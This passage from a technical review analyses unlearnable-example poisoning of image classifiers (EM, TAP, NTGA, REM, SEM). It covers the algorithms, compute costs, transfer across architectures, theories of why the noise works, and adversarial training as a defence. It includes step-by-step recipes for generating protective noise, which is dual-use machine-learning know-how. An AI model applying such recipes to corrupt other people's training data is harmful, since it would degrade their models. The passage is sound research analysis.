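A budget slightly above the training radius may not be enough, either. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* proves that noise able to withstand adversarial training exists when the budget is more than four times the training radius. For the usual budget of 8/255, this guarantee covers only radii below 2/255. REM works at larger radii in practice, but Zhu and colleagues find that it loses most of its effect between 4/255 and 6/255. A ResNet-18 trained on REM data reaches 39 per cent clean accuracy at the smaller radius and 82 per cent at the larger.

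Choosing the design radius also involves a trade-off between protection against adversarial training and protection against standard training. With a noise budget of 8/255, raising the design radius from 1/255 to 4/255 lowers the victim's clean accuracy from 86 to 48 per cent when the victim trains adversarially at a radius of 4/255, but raises it from 13 to 27 per cent under standard training. Fu and colleagues suggest setting the design radius to half the noise budget, which gave the most consistent protection across training radii.

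### Random transformations and the algorithm

Noise that solves this objective was fragile under the random flips and crops that victims commonly use. In these experiments on CIFAR-10, the victim randomly flips each image, pads it by four pixels on every side, and crops a random 32 × 32 square. Each image therefore has 162 possible versions, from nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and two orientations.

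Fu and colleagues therefore average over such transformations, a technique called expectation over transformation that researchers first developed to make adversarial examples more stable. With $t$ for a transformation drawn from the distribution $T$, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho_u}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[R_\theta\big(t(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

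The transformation is applied to the altered image, and the adversary then perturbs the result. A victim would use the same order, which lets the adversary choose a different perturbation for each transformed version of the image.

This example runs the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a design radius of 4/255. The step sizes also appear in the code that Fu and colleagues released.

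1. Draw a batch of 128 images and start with random noise inside the budget.
2. Draw five random transformations and apply each to the altered batch. For each version, take ten PGD steps of 0.8/255 in the direction that raises the loss. This gives five adversarial perturbations.
3. For each version, hold its perturbation fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise. Average the five gradients, move every pixel value 1.6/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip the noise to the budget.
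4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise has moved ten times.
5. Draw one more transformation, find a new adversarial perturbation, and update the surrogate's weights on the perturbed batch.

The owner does this for 5,000 batches, then freezes the surrogate and runs the noise steps once more on every training image to get the noise for release. Unlike Huang and colleagues' version of EM, the algorithm carries over only the surrogate's weights from one round to the next, not the noise.

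Step 3 approximates the gradient by treating the worst perturbation as a constant, to avoid passing the gradient back through all ten PGD steps that produced it. The exact gradient would require this because the worst perturbation changes when the noise does.

Even with this approximation, REM is expensive. Each of the ten noise steps handles five transformations, and each transformation takes ten gradients for the adversary and one for the noise. The surrogate's update takes another ten for the adversary and one for the weights. The number of gradient computations per batch is therefore

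$$10\times5\times(10+1)+(10+1)=561.$$

In Fu and colleagues' version of EM, each weight update takes 11 batch gradients, ten for the noise steps and one for the weights. REM takes 51 times as many, which agrees well with their reported running times on CIFAR-10 of 22.6 hours for REM and 0.4 hours for EM. Over 5,000 batches, REM needs about 2.8 million batch gradients. The victim's adversarial training needs 440,000 (40,000 batches with 11 gradients each), so the data owner computes more than six times as many gradients as the victim.

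### What happens without the transformations

When Fu and colleagues left out the transformations, the noise stopped working against adversarial training. With the design and training radii both set to 2/255, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 25.41 to 91.69 per cent, close to the 92.37 per cent it reaches on unaltered data. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 7 to 69 per cent.

REM adds an adversary and transformations to EM, and their other results make it possible to separate the effects of the two. If the design radius is zero, there is no adversary, and REM becomes EM with transformations. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a training radius of 2/255.

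| Noise | No transformations | With transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.43% (EM) | 75.42% |
| Adversary with radius 2/255 | 91.69% | 25.41% (REM) |

Neither the adversary nor the transformations help alone, and using the adversary without transformations gives weaker protection than plain EM. This is a problem for the loss-based argument, because the objective without transformations already includes the adversarial loss. Lowering that loss for the surrogate evidently doesn't guarantee that the noise will lower it for a victim who flips and crops the images.

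Noise made without the transformations gives no protection against adversarial training, but it does protect against standard training, contrary to Fu and colleagues' statement that it has no protective effect. Under standard training with the same random flips and crops, it reduces clean accuracy to 29 per cent for a design radius of 2/255. For a radius of 4/255, it reduces accuracy to 19 per cent, which is stronger protection than the full method's 27 per cent.

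The owner averages only over flips and crops, so other changes to the images, such as converting them to greyscale, may still remove the noise. *CUDA* (2023), a paper on making unlearnable data with convolutions, reports that a ResNet-18 in standard training on greyscale REM images reached 70.76 per cent accuracy on greyscale test images. Much of the noise therefore seems to depend on colour. Blurring also helps an adversarial trainer. With a noise budget of 16/255 and a training radius of 8/255, a 3 × 3 mean filter raised clean accuracy under REM from 36 to 69 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the same filter on unaltered data.

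### Other architectures and the DenseNet failure

Fu and colleagues computed REM noise on a ResNet-18 and tested it on five architectures, with the design radius and the training radius both set to 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the noise lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 90 to 41 per cent and a wide ResNet's from 91 to 48. It was weaker against VGG-16, whose accuracy fell from 88 to 65 per cent.

REM noise failed almost completely against DenseNet-121, which reached 81.48 per cent accuracy on altered data and 83.27 per cent on clean data. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was slightly higher on the altered images than on the clean ones (54.5 against 53.7 per cent). Fu and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121 itself may be partly responsible, since it does worse than the other networks in adversarial training even on clean data.

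Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) also computed REM noise on other surrogates in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, so their results can be used to check this. The table shows clean accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at a training radius of 4/255, with surrogates in rows and victims in columns.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
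| No noise | 87.5 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 91.2 |
| VGG-16 | 73.6 | 74.7 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 65.2 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 82.4 | 48.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.9 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 82.0 | 42.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 72.1 |

When the surrogate is also a DenseNet-121, the victim's accuracy drops to 60.5 per cent, so the network is not immune to REM, and much of the failure comes from the mismatch with the ResNet surrogate. But matching the surrogate to the victim doesn't always work best. VGG-16's accuracy falls furthest with noise from a ResNet-50, and noise from a VGG-16 surrogate is the weakest of the four even against a VGG-16 victim. ResNet-50 noise is more effective than ResNet-18 noise against all five victims, so ResNet-18, the usual surrogate, isn't the best choice here.

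The DenseNet failure also depends on how the victim trains. *CUDA* cites it as evidence that REM noise from a ResNet-18 doesn't transfer to DenseNet-121, but that claim is too broad. Under standard training, Zhu and colleagues measure 22 per cent clean accuracy for both DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, which has little in common with a ResNet. The noise works less well on very shallow networks. A three-layer fully connected network still reaches 49 per cent, compared with 62 when trained on clean data, whereas EM noise lowers it to 29.

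A larger noise budget also reduces the problem. With noise of 16/255 and an adversarial training radius of 8/255, DenseNet-121 reaches 59 per cent accuracy when trained on REM data and 76 per cent when trained on clean data.

### Stable error-minimising noise (SEM)

REM computes 561 gradients per batch, 500 of them to find adversarial perturbations while the owner computes the noise. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested in *Stable Unlearnable Example* whether this step is worth the computation. REM uses the adversary both to compute the noise and to train the surrogate, so they removed it from each in turn. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the altered CIFAR-10 images with a training radius of 4/255.

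| Perturbation while computing the noise | Perturbation while training the surrogate | Clean accuracy | Time to make the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial (REM) | 46.72% | 22 hours |
| Adversarial | None | 88.28% | 15 hours |
| None | Adversarial | 37.90% | 6 hours |
| Random | Adversarial (SEM) | 30.26% | 6 hours |

Removing the adversary from the surrogate's training destroys the protection, but removing it from the noise computation improves the protection. This agrees with the linear example, where the adversary could influence the noise only through the surrogate's weights. It also supports the explanation that EM fails because its surrogate is the wrong kind of network. The noise in the third row minimises the ordinary loss, as EM noise does, but on a surrogate undergoing adversarial training.

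SEM, the method in the last row, changes only step 2 of REM's algorithm. REM runs ten PGD steps to find each perturbation, whereas SEM draws the perturbation at each pixel uniformly at random between $-\rho_r$ and $\rho_r$. Liu and colleagues set $\rho_r$ equal to the design radius. The surrogate's update in step 5 still uses PGD.

According to Liu and colleagues, REM's noise is fitted too closely to similar perturbations. The owner can adjust the noise to each new perturbation while computing it, but after release the noise is fixed and the victim's perturbations keep changing. When they plotted the perturbations from both stages in two dimensions, those from REM's computation formed a narrow group, while those from the victim's training were more varied and looked more like random perturbations.

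A projection onto two dimensions is weak evidence by itself. Liu and colleagues also saved the surrogate and the noise at different stages of a REM run and measured how well each withstood an adversary. The surrogate's robustness correlated with protection at 0.96, and the noise's robustness at −0.59. But stages of the same run differ in many ways, and anything that grows as the surrogate trains will tend to correlate with protection. The experiment in the table is more convincing because it changes one component at a time.

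Replacing PGD inside REM with a more thorough search for the worst perturbation can make the noise much less effective. The victim's clean accuracy was 48 per cent with PGD but 81 with APGD, a more elaborate version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With one-step FGSM, it was 41.

It is less obvious why random perturbations are better than none, since they are far too weak to stand in for an adversary. In the linear example, a random perturbation of up to 4/255 typically moves the margin by about 0.025, roughly a hundredth of what an adversarial one does. But in a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, so averaging it over several random points near the image probably favours noise that works throughout the neighbourhood, much as averaging over crops favours noise that works in many positions. Increasing the number of samples from one to six per step lowered the victim's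 accuracy by nearly eight percentage points.

In the main comparison, at a training radius of 4/255, the victim's clean accuracy is lower under SEM than under REM: 32 per cent compared with 48 on CIFAR-10, 20 compared with 27 on CIFAR-100, and 38 compared with 42 on 100 classes of ImageNet. On a small face-recognition task with ten people, both methods leave the victim at about 11 per cent, close to random guessing.

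SEM has the same weakness with DenseNet-121, which reaches 78 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also fails against VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy is 57.1 per cent with or without the noise, while REM lowers it to 49 per cent. A victim with some clean images can partly avoid the damage by stopping training early. When half of the validation images were clean, the victim in Liu and colleagues' experiments reached up to 57 per cent on CIFAR-10.

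They report that SEM takes 5.8 hours and REM 22.6, which makes SEM 3.9 times as fast. By the count above, SEM needs only 61 gradients per batch compared with REM's 561, but both methods also spend time drawing and applying the transformations. The real speedup may be smaller than 3.9. Removing the adversary from the surrogate's training saves just 10 of REM's gradients, which can't explain a drop from 22 hours to 15. Fu and colleagues also measured exactly 22.6 hours on an older graphics card, so the figure may come from their paper. If REM takes about 15 hours on the newer hardware, SEM is roughly two and a half times as fast.

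Fang and colleagues also blame REM's surrogate, but for a different reason. They argue that it isn't robust, because the images used to update it are nearly identical to EM's when the design radius is smaller than the budget. This seems to conflict with REM's algorithm, which updates the surrogate on adversarially perturbed images. Their remedy still resembles Liu and colleagues'. They compute the noise without an adversary, train the surrogate with one, and add a penalty that pushes the surrogate's predictions on clean images towards equal probabilities for every class. On CIFAR-10 at a training radius of 4/255, this combination reduces a ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 23 per cent.

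## Whether the four noises work as shortcuts

EM, TAP, NTGA and REM optimise different things, yet all four ruin a victim's standard training. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* proposes that the noise in all such attacks acts as a shortcut, an easy clue to the label that the victim learns instead of the picture. A well-known natural example is a network that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the grass is missing. If the explanation is right, availability noise is an artificial shortcut, too faint for people to notice.

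Part of this claim is easy to measure. Take each image's noise $\delta_i$ on its own and pair it with the image's label $y_i$. The noise is linearly separable if there is a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class $k$ such that

$$w_{y_i}\cdot\delta_i+b_{y_i}\;>\;w_k\cdot\delta_i+b_k\qquad\text{for every image } i \text{ and every } k\neq y_i.$$

On CIFAR-10, linear classifiers trained only on the noise reached 100 per cent training accuracy for EM, NTGA and targeted TAP, and 91.5 per cent for untargeted TAP. On clean images they reached only 49.9 per cent. The results for EM and TAP hardly changed when the surrogate used smooth activation functions instead of the usual piecewise linear ones, so the noise's linear separability isn't a by-product of piecewise linear activations.

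The noise patterns within a class must have a lot in common for a linear classifier to fit them this well, even though the owner computed a separate one for each image. With two classes and random labels, a linear classifier can separate only about twice as many random points as it has inputs, and here it has 3,072 inputs and 50,000 patterns. The paper predates most work on REM, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also got 100 per cent for REM noise in 2023.

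That shows the clue exists, but not that victim models rely on it. The shortcut explanation also requires that separable noise be enough to ruin a victim model. A stronger version adds that noise must be separable to work.

### Is separable noise enough?

To test the first of these, *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* makes separable noise without a surrogate, gradients or even the images. For CIFAR-10 the recipe is roughly this:

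1. Assign each class a different corner of a 25-dimensional cube. For each image, draw a random point near its class's corner.
2. Arrange the point's 25 coordinates in a five-by-five grid and enlarge each one into a block of 8 × 8 pixels.
3. Crop the result to 32 × 32 pixels, scale it down and add it to the image.

Generating this noise takes less than three seconds for the whole dataset, compared with about an hour for EM or TAP on the same server. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reaches 13.5 per cent clean accuracy, down from 94.7 per cent. It reaches 9 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 11 per cent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In a face-recognition test with 10,575 people, 50 of whom had this noise in their photographs, the network recognised those 50 people 13.6 per cent of the time and the others more than 80 per cent.

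The synthetic noise has a slightly different budget, which limits its overall (Euclidean) length to $\sqrt{3072}\times6/255\approx1.30$. Noise limited to 8/255 per value can be as long as 1.74, so the synthetic noise is smaller overall, but it may change individual values by more than 8/255. This difference doesn't seem important enough to explain why noise that contains only an easy class signal can do about as much damage as noise that took hours to optimise.

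But another experiment in the same paper shows that "sufficient" is too strong. When each pixel got its own coordinate instead of sharing one with its block, the noise was still separable by construction, but victims who trained with the usual random flips and crops kept a high clean accuracy. Shifting an image by a few pixels scrambles a fine-grained pattern but leaves most of an 8 × 8 block in place. The noise therefore has to stay easy to separate after the victim's processing, which a linear fit to the released noise doesn't test. The model also has to learn the noise quickly, because early stopping can protect the victim even from random class-wise noise, which is perfectly separable.

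### Does the noise have to be separable?

The only evidence that the property was necessary was that every attack in the 2022 comparison had it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a counterexample in autoregressive noise. An owner generates this noise by starting with a few random pixels and using a fixed formula to compute each further pixel from its neighbours. Each class has its own formula.

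A linear classifier fits only 39.6 per cent of this noise, compared with 53.9 per cent of clean images in the same study. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images is only 13.8 per cent accurate on clean ones. The linear classifier probably fits the noise poorly because the starting pixels are random, so no pixel is consistently lighter or darker in one class, and a weighted sum of pixels reveals little. But a small convolutional filter can check across the whole image whether neighbouring pixels follow a particular rule. A two-layer convolutional network is enough to separate the classes, which led Sandoval-Segura and colleagues to suggest that effective noise is "simple" rather than linearly separable.

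This is consistent with the noise being a shortcut, but not with the shortcut having to be linear. It leaves open whether the four main methods depend on linear separability, since none of them produces autoregressive noise.

To test whether the noise works as a shortcut, Zhu and colleagues compared its linear separability with the victim's loss of accuracy across nine attacks and found a rank correlation of 0.03. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all nine attacks work and six of them produce noise that is more than 96 per cent separable, so most of the ranking depends on tiny differences. It does show that separability can't predict which of two effective attacks is stronger.

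### Separable noise and separable images

The victim trains on altered images, not on the noise alone. A linear classifier computes $w\cdot x+w\cdot\delta$ on an altered image, and it can use the noise only if the second term stands out from the variation in the first. So noise can be perfectly separable without making the altered images separable.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted logistic regression to altered CIFAR-10 images for this reason. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had already reported the same test in an appendix, although Hapuarachchi and Xiong write that earlier studies had examined only the noise. The table gives the linear classifiers' training accuracy in per cent. Hapuarachchi and Xiong call the TAP noise "error-maximising".

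| Training data | Noise alone, Zhu and colleagues | Images, Zhu and colleagues | Images, Hapuarachchi and Xiong | Images, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 99.32 | 99.37 | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| NTGA | 99.94 | 95.02 | 99.79 | 31.48 |
| REM | 92.97 | 81.46 | 77.82 | 77.21 |
| TAP | 86.53 | 56.96 | 76.12 | 62.40 |
| Autoregressive | 42.09 | 48.13 | 48.75 | 53.97 |
| No noise | – | 47.99 | 48.04 | 53.94 |

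EM makes the images themselves almost perfectly separable. REM and TAP make them only partly separable, although their noise is easy to classify on its own. The three studies report very different results for NTGA. The 31 per cent figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that adding a clear class signal made the images much harder to fit than clean ones. It also conflicts with another experiment in the same paper, which works only if a linear classifier can detect NTGA's noise in the images.

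In that experiment, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried to remove the noise by orthogonal projection. They first trained a linear classifier on the altered images for 20 epochs, which gave a matrix $W$ with 3,072 rows and one column for each of the ten classes. They then computed an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the space that these columns span, and replaced every image $x$ with

$$x_r=x-QQ^{\top}x.$$

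Since $W^{\top}x_r=0$, the linear classifier now gives every image the same output. The other 3,062 dimensions are unchanged, and a new ResNet-18 trains on the resulting images. The table shows its clean accuracy with and without this step.

| Training data | Standard training | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 94.37% | 90.16% |
| EM, class-wise | 14.49% | 89.98% |
| EM, sample-wise | 24.56% | 65.17% |
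| NTGA | 40.78% | 82.21% |
| TAP | 7.96% | 14.74% |
| REM | 26.86% | 25.83% |

Removing ten directions undoes nearly all the damage from class-wise EM, most of the damage from NTGA, and more than half from sample-wise EM. This is much better evidence for the shortcut explanation than a linear fit, because it shows that the victim's failure depended on the part of the data a linear classifier could use.

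The failures with TAP and REM are harder to interpret. When trained on those images, the linear classifier learned weights much like those it learned from clean images. It had therefore mostly learned the image content rather than the noise, and the projection removed the wrong directions. The noise may still contain a linear signal that this method couldn't find. Researchers could run a better test by computing $W$ from the noise alone, which a victim couldn't do without the clean images.

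When Zhu and colleagues repeated the projection, they got similar results for sample-wise EM (72 per cent), NTGA (78) and REM (30). But for autoregressive noise they got 85 per cent, whereas Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had got 13. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, which slightly weakens the main counterexample to linear separability.

### Do victims become more linear?

Liu and colleagues make effective noise using only a linear classifier, a method they call Perturbation-Induced Linearization. They think it works because, when a linear rule is the easiest way to fit the altered data, a deep network learns something close to that rule and doesn't develop the complex features it needs for real photographs. They suggest that other attacks unintentionally cause the same change.

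They measured linearity indirectly, by attacking the trained network with one-step FGSM. A single step works best when the loss changes at a steady rate, so they took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a more linear network. They trained networks on data in which half the images were altered and compared their drop in accuracy with that of networks trained on clean images. With a step of 1/255, the additional drop was 13 percentage points for EM, 17 for REM, 18 for NTGA and 25 for TAP. It was positive for every attack and step size they tried.

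A network whose output changes sharply with small changes to the image would also do badly on this test, whether or not it was linear, because it is easy to attack in one step. TAP victims may be especially fragile because they learn from images that contain adversarial noise. Comparing the network's output near an image with its linear approximation would test linearity more directly.

Another weakness is that the experiment uses networks trained on a mixture of clean and altered images. Such networks are still accurate on clean images; with Liu and colleagues' own noise, clean accuracy was 90 per cent when half the data was altered. So the experiment finds the supposed cause of the damage in networks that are almost undamaged. This gap in the argument remains even though the experiment would be difficult to run on fully altered data, where a victim's accuracy is already down to 20 per cent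 and cannot fall much further.

The success of noise generated with a linear surrogate is more persuasive evidence. EM and NTGA make the images almost linearly separable, so victims plausibly learn a nearly linear rule. The case is weaker for REM and TAP, because a linear classifier fits their images much less well.

### The mutual-information account

Zhu and colleagues object that linear shortcuts don't explain why deep networks lose so much more accuracy than linear ones. Training on EM images instead of clean ones lowers a linear classifier's accuracy on clean test images from 39 to 32 per cent, and a ResNet-18's from 94 to 24 per cent. The linear classifier has much less accuracy to lose, but even its proportional loss is small, although it fits the altered images almost perfectly. These results are also a problem for Liu and colleagues, because a ResNet-18 that had simply turned into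 a linear classifier should do about as well as one, not worse.

Zhu and colleagues look instead at the victim's features, the numbers that its last layer receives. Let $Z$ be the features of a clean image and $Z'$ those of its altered version. Their mutual information is

$$I(Z,Z')=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Z,Z')}{p(Z)\,p(Z')}\right],$$

which is zero if the two are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other. The proposal is that effective noise lowers this quantity: what the victim extracts from an altered image then has less to do with what it extracts from the clean one.

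Mutual information is very hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions. Zhu and colleagues therefore project the features onto single random directions, estimate the mutual information of the projections with a histogram, and average over 2,000 random choices of direction. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate is 0.712 for clean data, 0.675 for random noise, 0.640 for EM, 0.629 for REM, 0.613 for NTGA and 0.587 for TAP. Clean accuracy is 24 per cent for EM, 23 for REM and NTGA, and 11 for TAP. TAP has both the lowest mutual information and the lowest clean accuracy, so this account fits TAP, unlike the one based on linear separability. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar pattern.

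Over ten kinds of noise, the drop in mutual information has a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with 0.03 for linear separability, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the ten include random noise, which does nothing, and a new attack they designed to lower mutual information. Their figures for the eight existing attacks alone give a correlation of 0.57. That is still higher than the correlation for separability, but eight attacks are too few to establish much.

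Their theoretical argument has a gap as well. Under some assumptions about the features, they prove that

$$R_{\text{clean}}\;\le\;R_{\text{altered}}-4\,I(Z,Z')+4H(Y)+\tfrac12 d,$$

where $R$ is the victim's expected error, $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels and $d$ measures how far apart the two sets of features are. Lower mutual information raises the right-hand side. But this is an upper bound on the clean error, so raising it only weakens a guarantee that the victim will do well. It doesn't force the victim to do badly.

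Adversarial training can test whether lower mutual information causes the damage. With a training radius of 8/255, it reduces a ResNet-18's accuracy loss on EM data from 70 percentage points to half a point. If lower mutual information caused that loss, mutual information should recover too, but it drops by 0.073 under adversarial training and 0.072 under standard training. Random noise accounts for more of the drop under adversarial training (0.052 compared with 0.038), so the part specific to EM shrinks, but only by about 40 per cent, while the accuracy loss almost disappears.

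The best evidence that mutual information plays a causal role comes from changing the noise. When Zhu and colleagues added a term to EM that lowers mutual information, the victim's accuracy fell from 24 to 16 per cent. Their own attack, which makes the features of altered images in the same class as alike as possible, lowers it to 10 per cent. But a linear classifier fits 99.9 per cent of the images from that attack. Making a class's features alike also makes a better shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shortcut or the lower mutual information caused the drop in accuracy. Mutual information seems more useful for describing what happened to a victim than for explaining why it happened.

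### What victims of each method learn

Two tests from the section on EM also help to compare the other methods. Liu and colleagues moved noise to another picture, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained the victim's last layer on clean images. For comparison, an untrained network with a retrained last layer reaches 36 per cent. EM fits the shortcut explanation best, since its victims often follow the noise and have few useful features.

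NTGA victims rely on the noise. When it is added to a clean test image, they predict the noise's label 88 per cent of the time. But they also learn a good deal about the pictures. Their features keep improving throughout training, and with a new last layer they reach 57 per cent accuracy. With autoregressive noise and random class-wise noise, useful features appear in the first few epochs and the noise then overwrites them. So a victim can use the noise in place of the picture when it makes predictions and still learn features that someone could reuse.

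TAP victims have the most useful features. Their clean accuracy is only 8 per cent, but it reaches 70 per cent with a new last layer. The accuracy with a new last layer again improves until the end of training. This fits the wrong-class explanation from the section on TAP, because a new last layer can attach the right labels to those features.

That explanation is compatible with separability, since a linear classifier can pick out the features that a class's noise has in common. This would also explain why targeted noise is perfectly separable and untargeted noise slightly less so. But separability alone doesn't account for TAP's below-chance accuracy, because the synthetic noise, which resembles no class, leaves accuracy just above chance.

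REM is the hardest of the four to explain. A linear classifier can easily classify its noise, and its victims' features are nearly as poor as those of EM victims, at 41 per cent. Both results suggest a shortcut. Yet when Liu and colleagues moved REM noise to a clean test image, the victim predicted the noise's label only 18 per cent of the time. The owner fits each pattern to its own image, so the victim may rely on the combination of the two. Nobody seems to have tested this, and none of the linear accounts predicts it.

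## Measured protection under standard and adversarial training

Adversarial training limits how far any small noise can lower clean accuracy, whatever the victim model learns from the noise. Tao and colleagues proved this in 2021 for a training radius at least as large as the noise budget. Most comparisons of the four methods use smaller radii, where the proof doesn't apply, but a radius well below the budget is usually enough to limit the drop in accuracy.

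### A bound on the clean loss

Suppose the owner has changed each image by noise $\delta$ no larger than the budget $\varepsilon$, and the victim's training radius $\rho_a$ is at least $\varepsilon$. Then for every classifier $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|a\|\le\rho_a}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta+a),y\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the ordinary loss on clean images. The right side is the loss that adversarial training minimises on the altered ones.

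The proof uses the same cancellation that limits REM's design radius. The victim's perturbation can be $a=-\delta$, which restores the clean image, so the adversarial loss on an altered image is at least the ordinary loss on its original. Averaging over all images gives the bound. The argument doesn't depend on how the owner computed the noise, so it also covers future methods.

However, the bound can be very loose. It guarantees that the model's error rate on clean images is no higher than the share of altered images that some permitted perturbation would make it misclassify. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, networks adversarially trained on clean data classify only about 50 per cent of test images correctly under attack. Even with no noise, the theorem would therefore guarantee a clean accuracy of only about 50 per cent, although such networks reach about 85 per cent.

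The theorem also does not guarantee that training will succeed. If the noise keeps the adversarial loss high, the clean loss may be high too, so an owner can still harm the victim's model by making the altered images hard to fit robustly. Tao and colleagues also note that their defence relies on generalisation, because the victim lowers the loss on a finite training set while the theorem concerns the whole population of images.

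### How adversarial training changes the classifier

The statistical model from the section on TAP, with one strong feature and $d$ weak ones of mean $\eta y$, also shows what adversarial training does to a classifier. Keep $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.01$ from there, but take $d=20{,}000$, and let both the owner and the victim change each feature by up to $2\eta$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then has a clean accuracy of

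$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|}\right),\qquad \mu=(1,\eta,\dots,\eta).$$

The table gives the best weights for each kind of training data, with the weight on the strong feature first and the weight on each weak feature second.

| Training data | Weights, standard training | Clean accuracy | Weights, adversarial training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1, 0.01 | 95.8% | 1, 0 | 84.1% |
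| Weak features shifted towards the wrong class | 1, −0.01 | 28.2% | 1, 0 | 84.1% |
| Weak features strengthened | 1, 0.03 | 94.6% | 0.98, 0.01 | 95.8% |

In the second row, the noise changes the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. A classifier that gives these features negative weights gains $\eta$ from each on average, but the victim's own perturbation takes away $2\eta$. Using them is a net loss, so adversarial training sets their weights to zero and uses only the strong feature.

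In the third row, the noise has raised the mean to $3\eta y$. The perturbation subtracts $2\eta y$, which restores the original mean of $\eta y$. Training therefore produces almost exactly the classifier that standard training would produce on clean data.

The first row isn't in Tao and colleagues' comparison, but it follows from the same reasoning. The perturbation also outweighs the weak features on unaltered data, so adversarial training alone lowers accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The fair baseline for a victim who trains adversarially is therefore adversarial training on clean data, and compared with that baseline, noise towards the wrong class has no effect here.

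The model doesn't explain why EM noise lowers the accuracy of deep networks so much. Strengthening the weak features lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points in this example, and by at most about 3.5 points with the same $\sigma$ and any number of weak features, whereas EM lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy from about 95 per cent to about 20. One likely reason is that the attack in the model can only strengthen features that clean images already have, while a shortcut can be a pattern that clean images lack.

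### Tests with a radius equal to the budget

Tao and colleagues tested the case the theorem covers on CIFAR-10, with the noise budget and training radius both set to 8/255. Their noise towards a wrong class closely resembles TAP. They describe their noise towards the correct class as a special case of EM, but it is much weaker because its surrogate is fixed. The table shows the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 in per cent. "Friendly" adversarial training is a variant that stops searching for a perturbation soon after the model misclassifies the image.

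| Noise | Standard training | Adversarial training | Friendly adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 85.2 | 87.4 |
| DeepConfuse | 15.8 | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Towards a wrong class, sample-wise | 15.7 | 84.2 | 86.1 |
| Towards the correct class, sample-wise | 61.4 | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| Towards a wrong class, class-wise | 9.4 | 86.4 | 84.4 |
| Towards the correct class, class-wise | 13.6 | 83.2 | 84.2 |
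| Random, class-wise | 10.1 | 84.6 | 87.8 |

With ordinary adversarial training, no noise lowers the victim's accuracy by more than 2.4 points compared with clean data. Friendly adversarial training is more accurate in every row but one. The sample-wise results follow the order in the statistical model, where strengthened features help an adversarial trainer, but the class-wise results reverse it. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

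The victim needs to train with worst-case perturbations, since training with random noise of the same size raised accuracy under the TAP-like noise only from 15.7 to 17.3 per cent.

The evidence at equal radius is less complete for the four main methods. Zhu and colleagues report that EM leaves the victim only half a point below the clean baseline at 8/255. For NTGA, Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), in which adversarially trained networks were almost as accurate with NTGA noise as without it.

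Fowl and colleagues report 83.01 per cent accuracy for TAP under adversarial training, averaged over five runs, but they don't state the radius. They compare this with 94.56 per cent for standard training on clean data and conclude that no defence effectively recovers the lost accuracy. A fairer baseline is adversarial training on clean data, which reaches 85.2 per cent in the table at a radius of 8/255. If they used the same radius, adversarial training itself probably caused most of the gap, and TAP only about two points.

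### The four methods at smaller radii

The most complete comparison comes from Fu and colleagues, who generated all four kinds of noise themselves with a budget of 8/255. They trained a ResNet-18 on each altered version of CIFAR-10 at five training radii, with zero meaning standard training. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent, and the REM noise has a design radius of 4/255.

| Training radius | No noise | EM | TAP | NTGA | REM |
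|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 16.27 | 27.09 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 41.53 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 85.13 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 89.41 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 88.96 | 48.16 |

Under standard training, EM protects best and REM worst. This ranking differs from the one in the TAP paper, where TAP reduced a ResNet-18 to 6 or 7 per cent accuracy. Fu and colleagues wrote their own version of TAP, which is evidently weaker than the original.

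TAP fails first, as adversarial training with a radius of just 1/255 raises the victim's accuracy from 22.51 to 92.16 per cent, less than two points below the clean baseline. NTGA still gives partial protection at 1/255 but little at 2/255. EM lasts slightly longer but has little effect by 3/255. REM still lowers the victim's accuracy by 41 points at 4/255.

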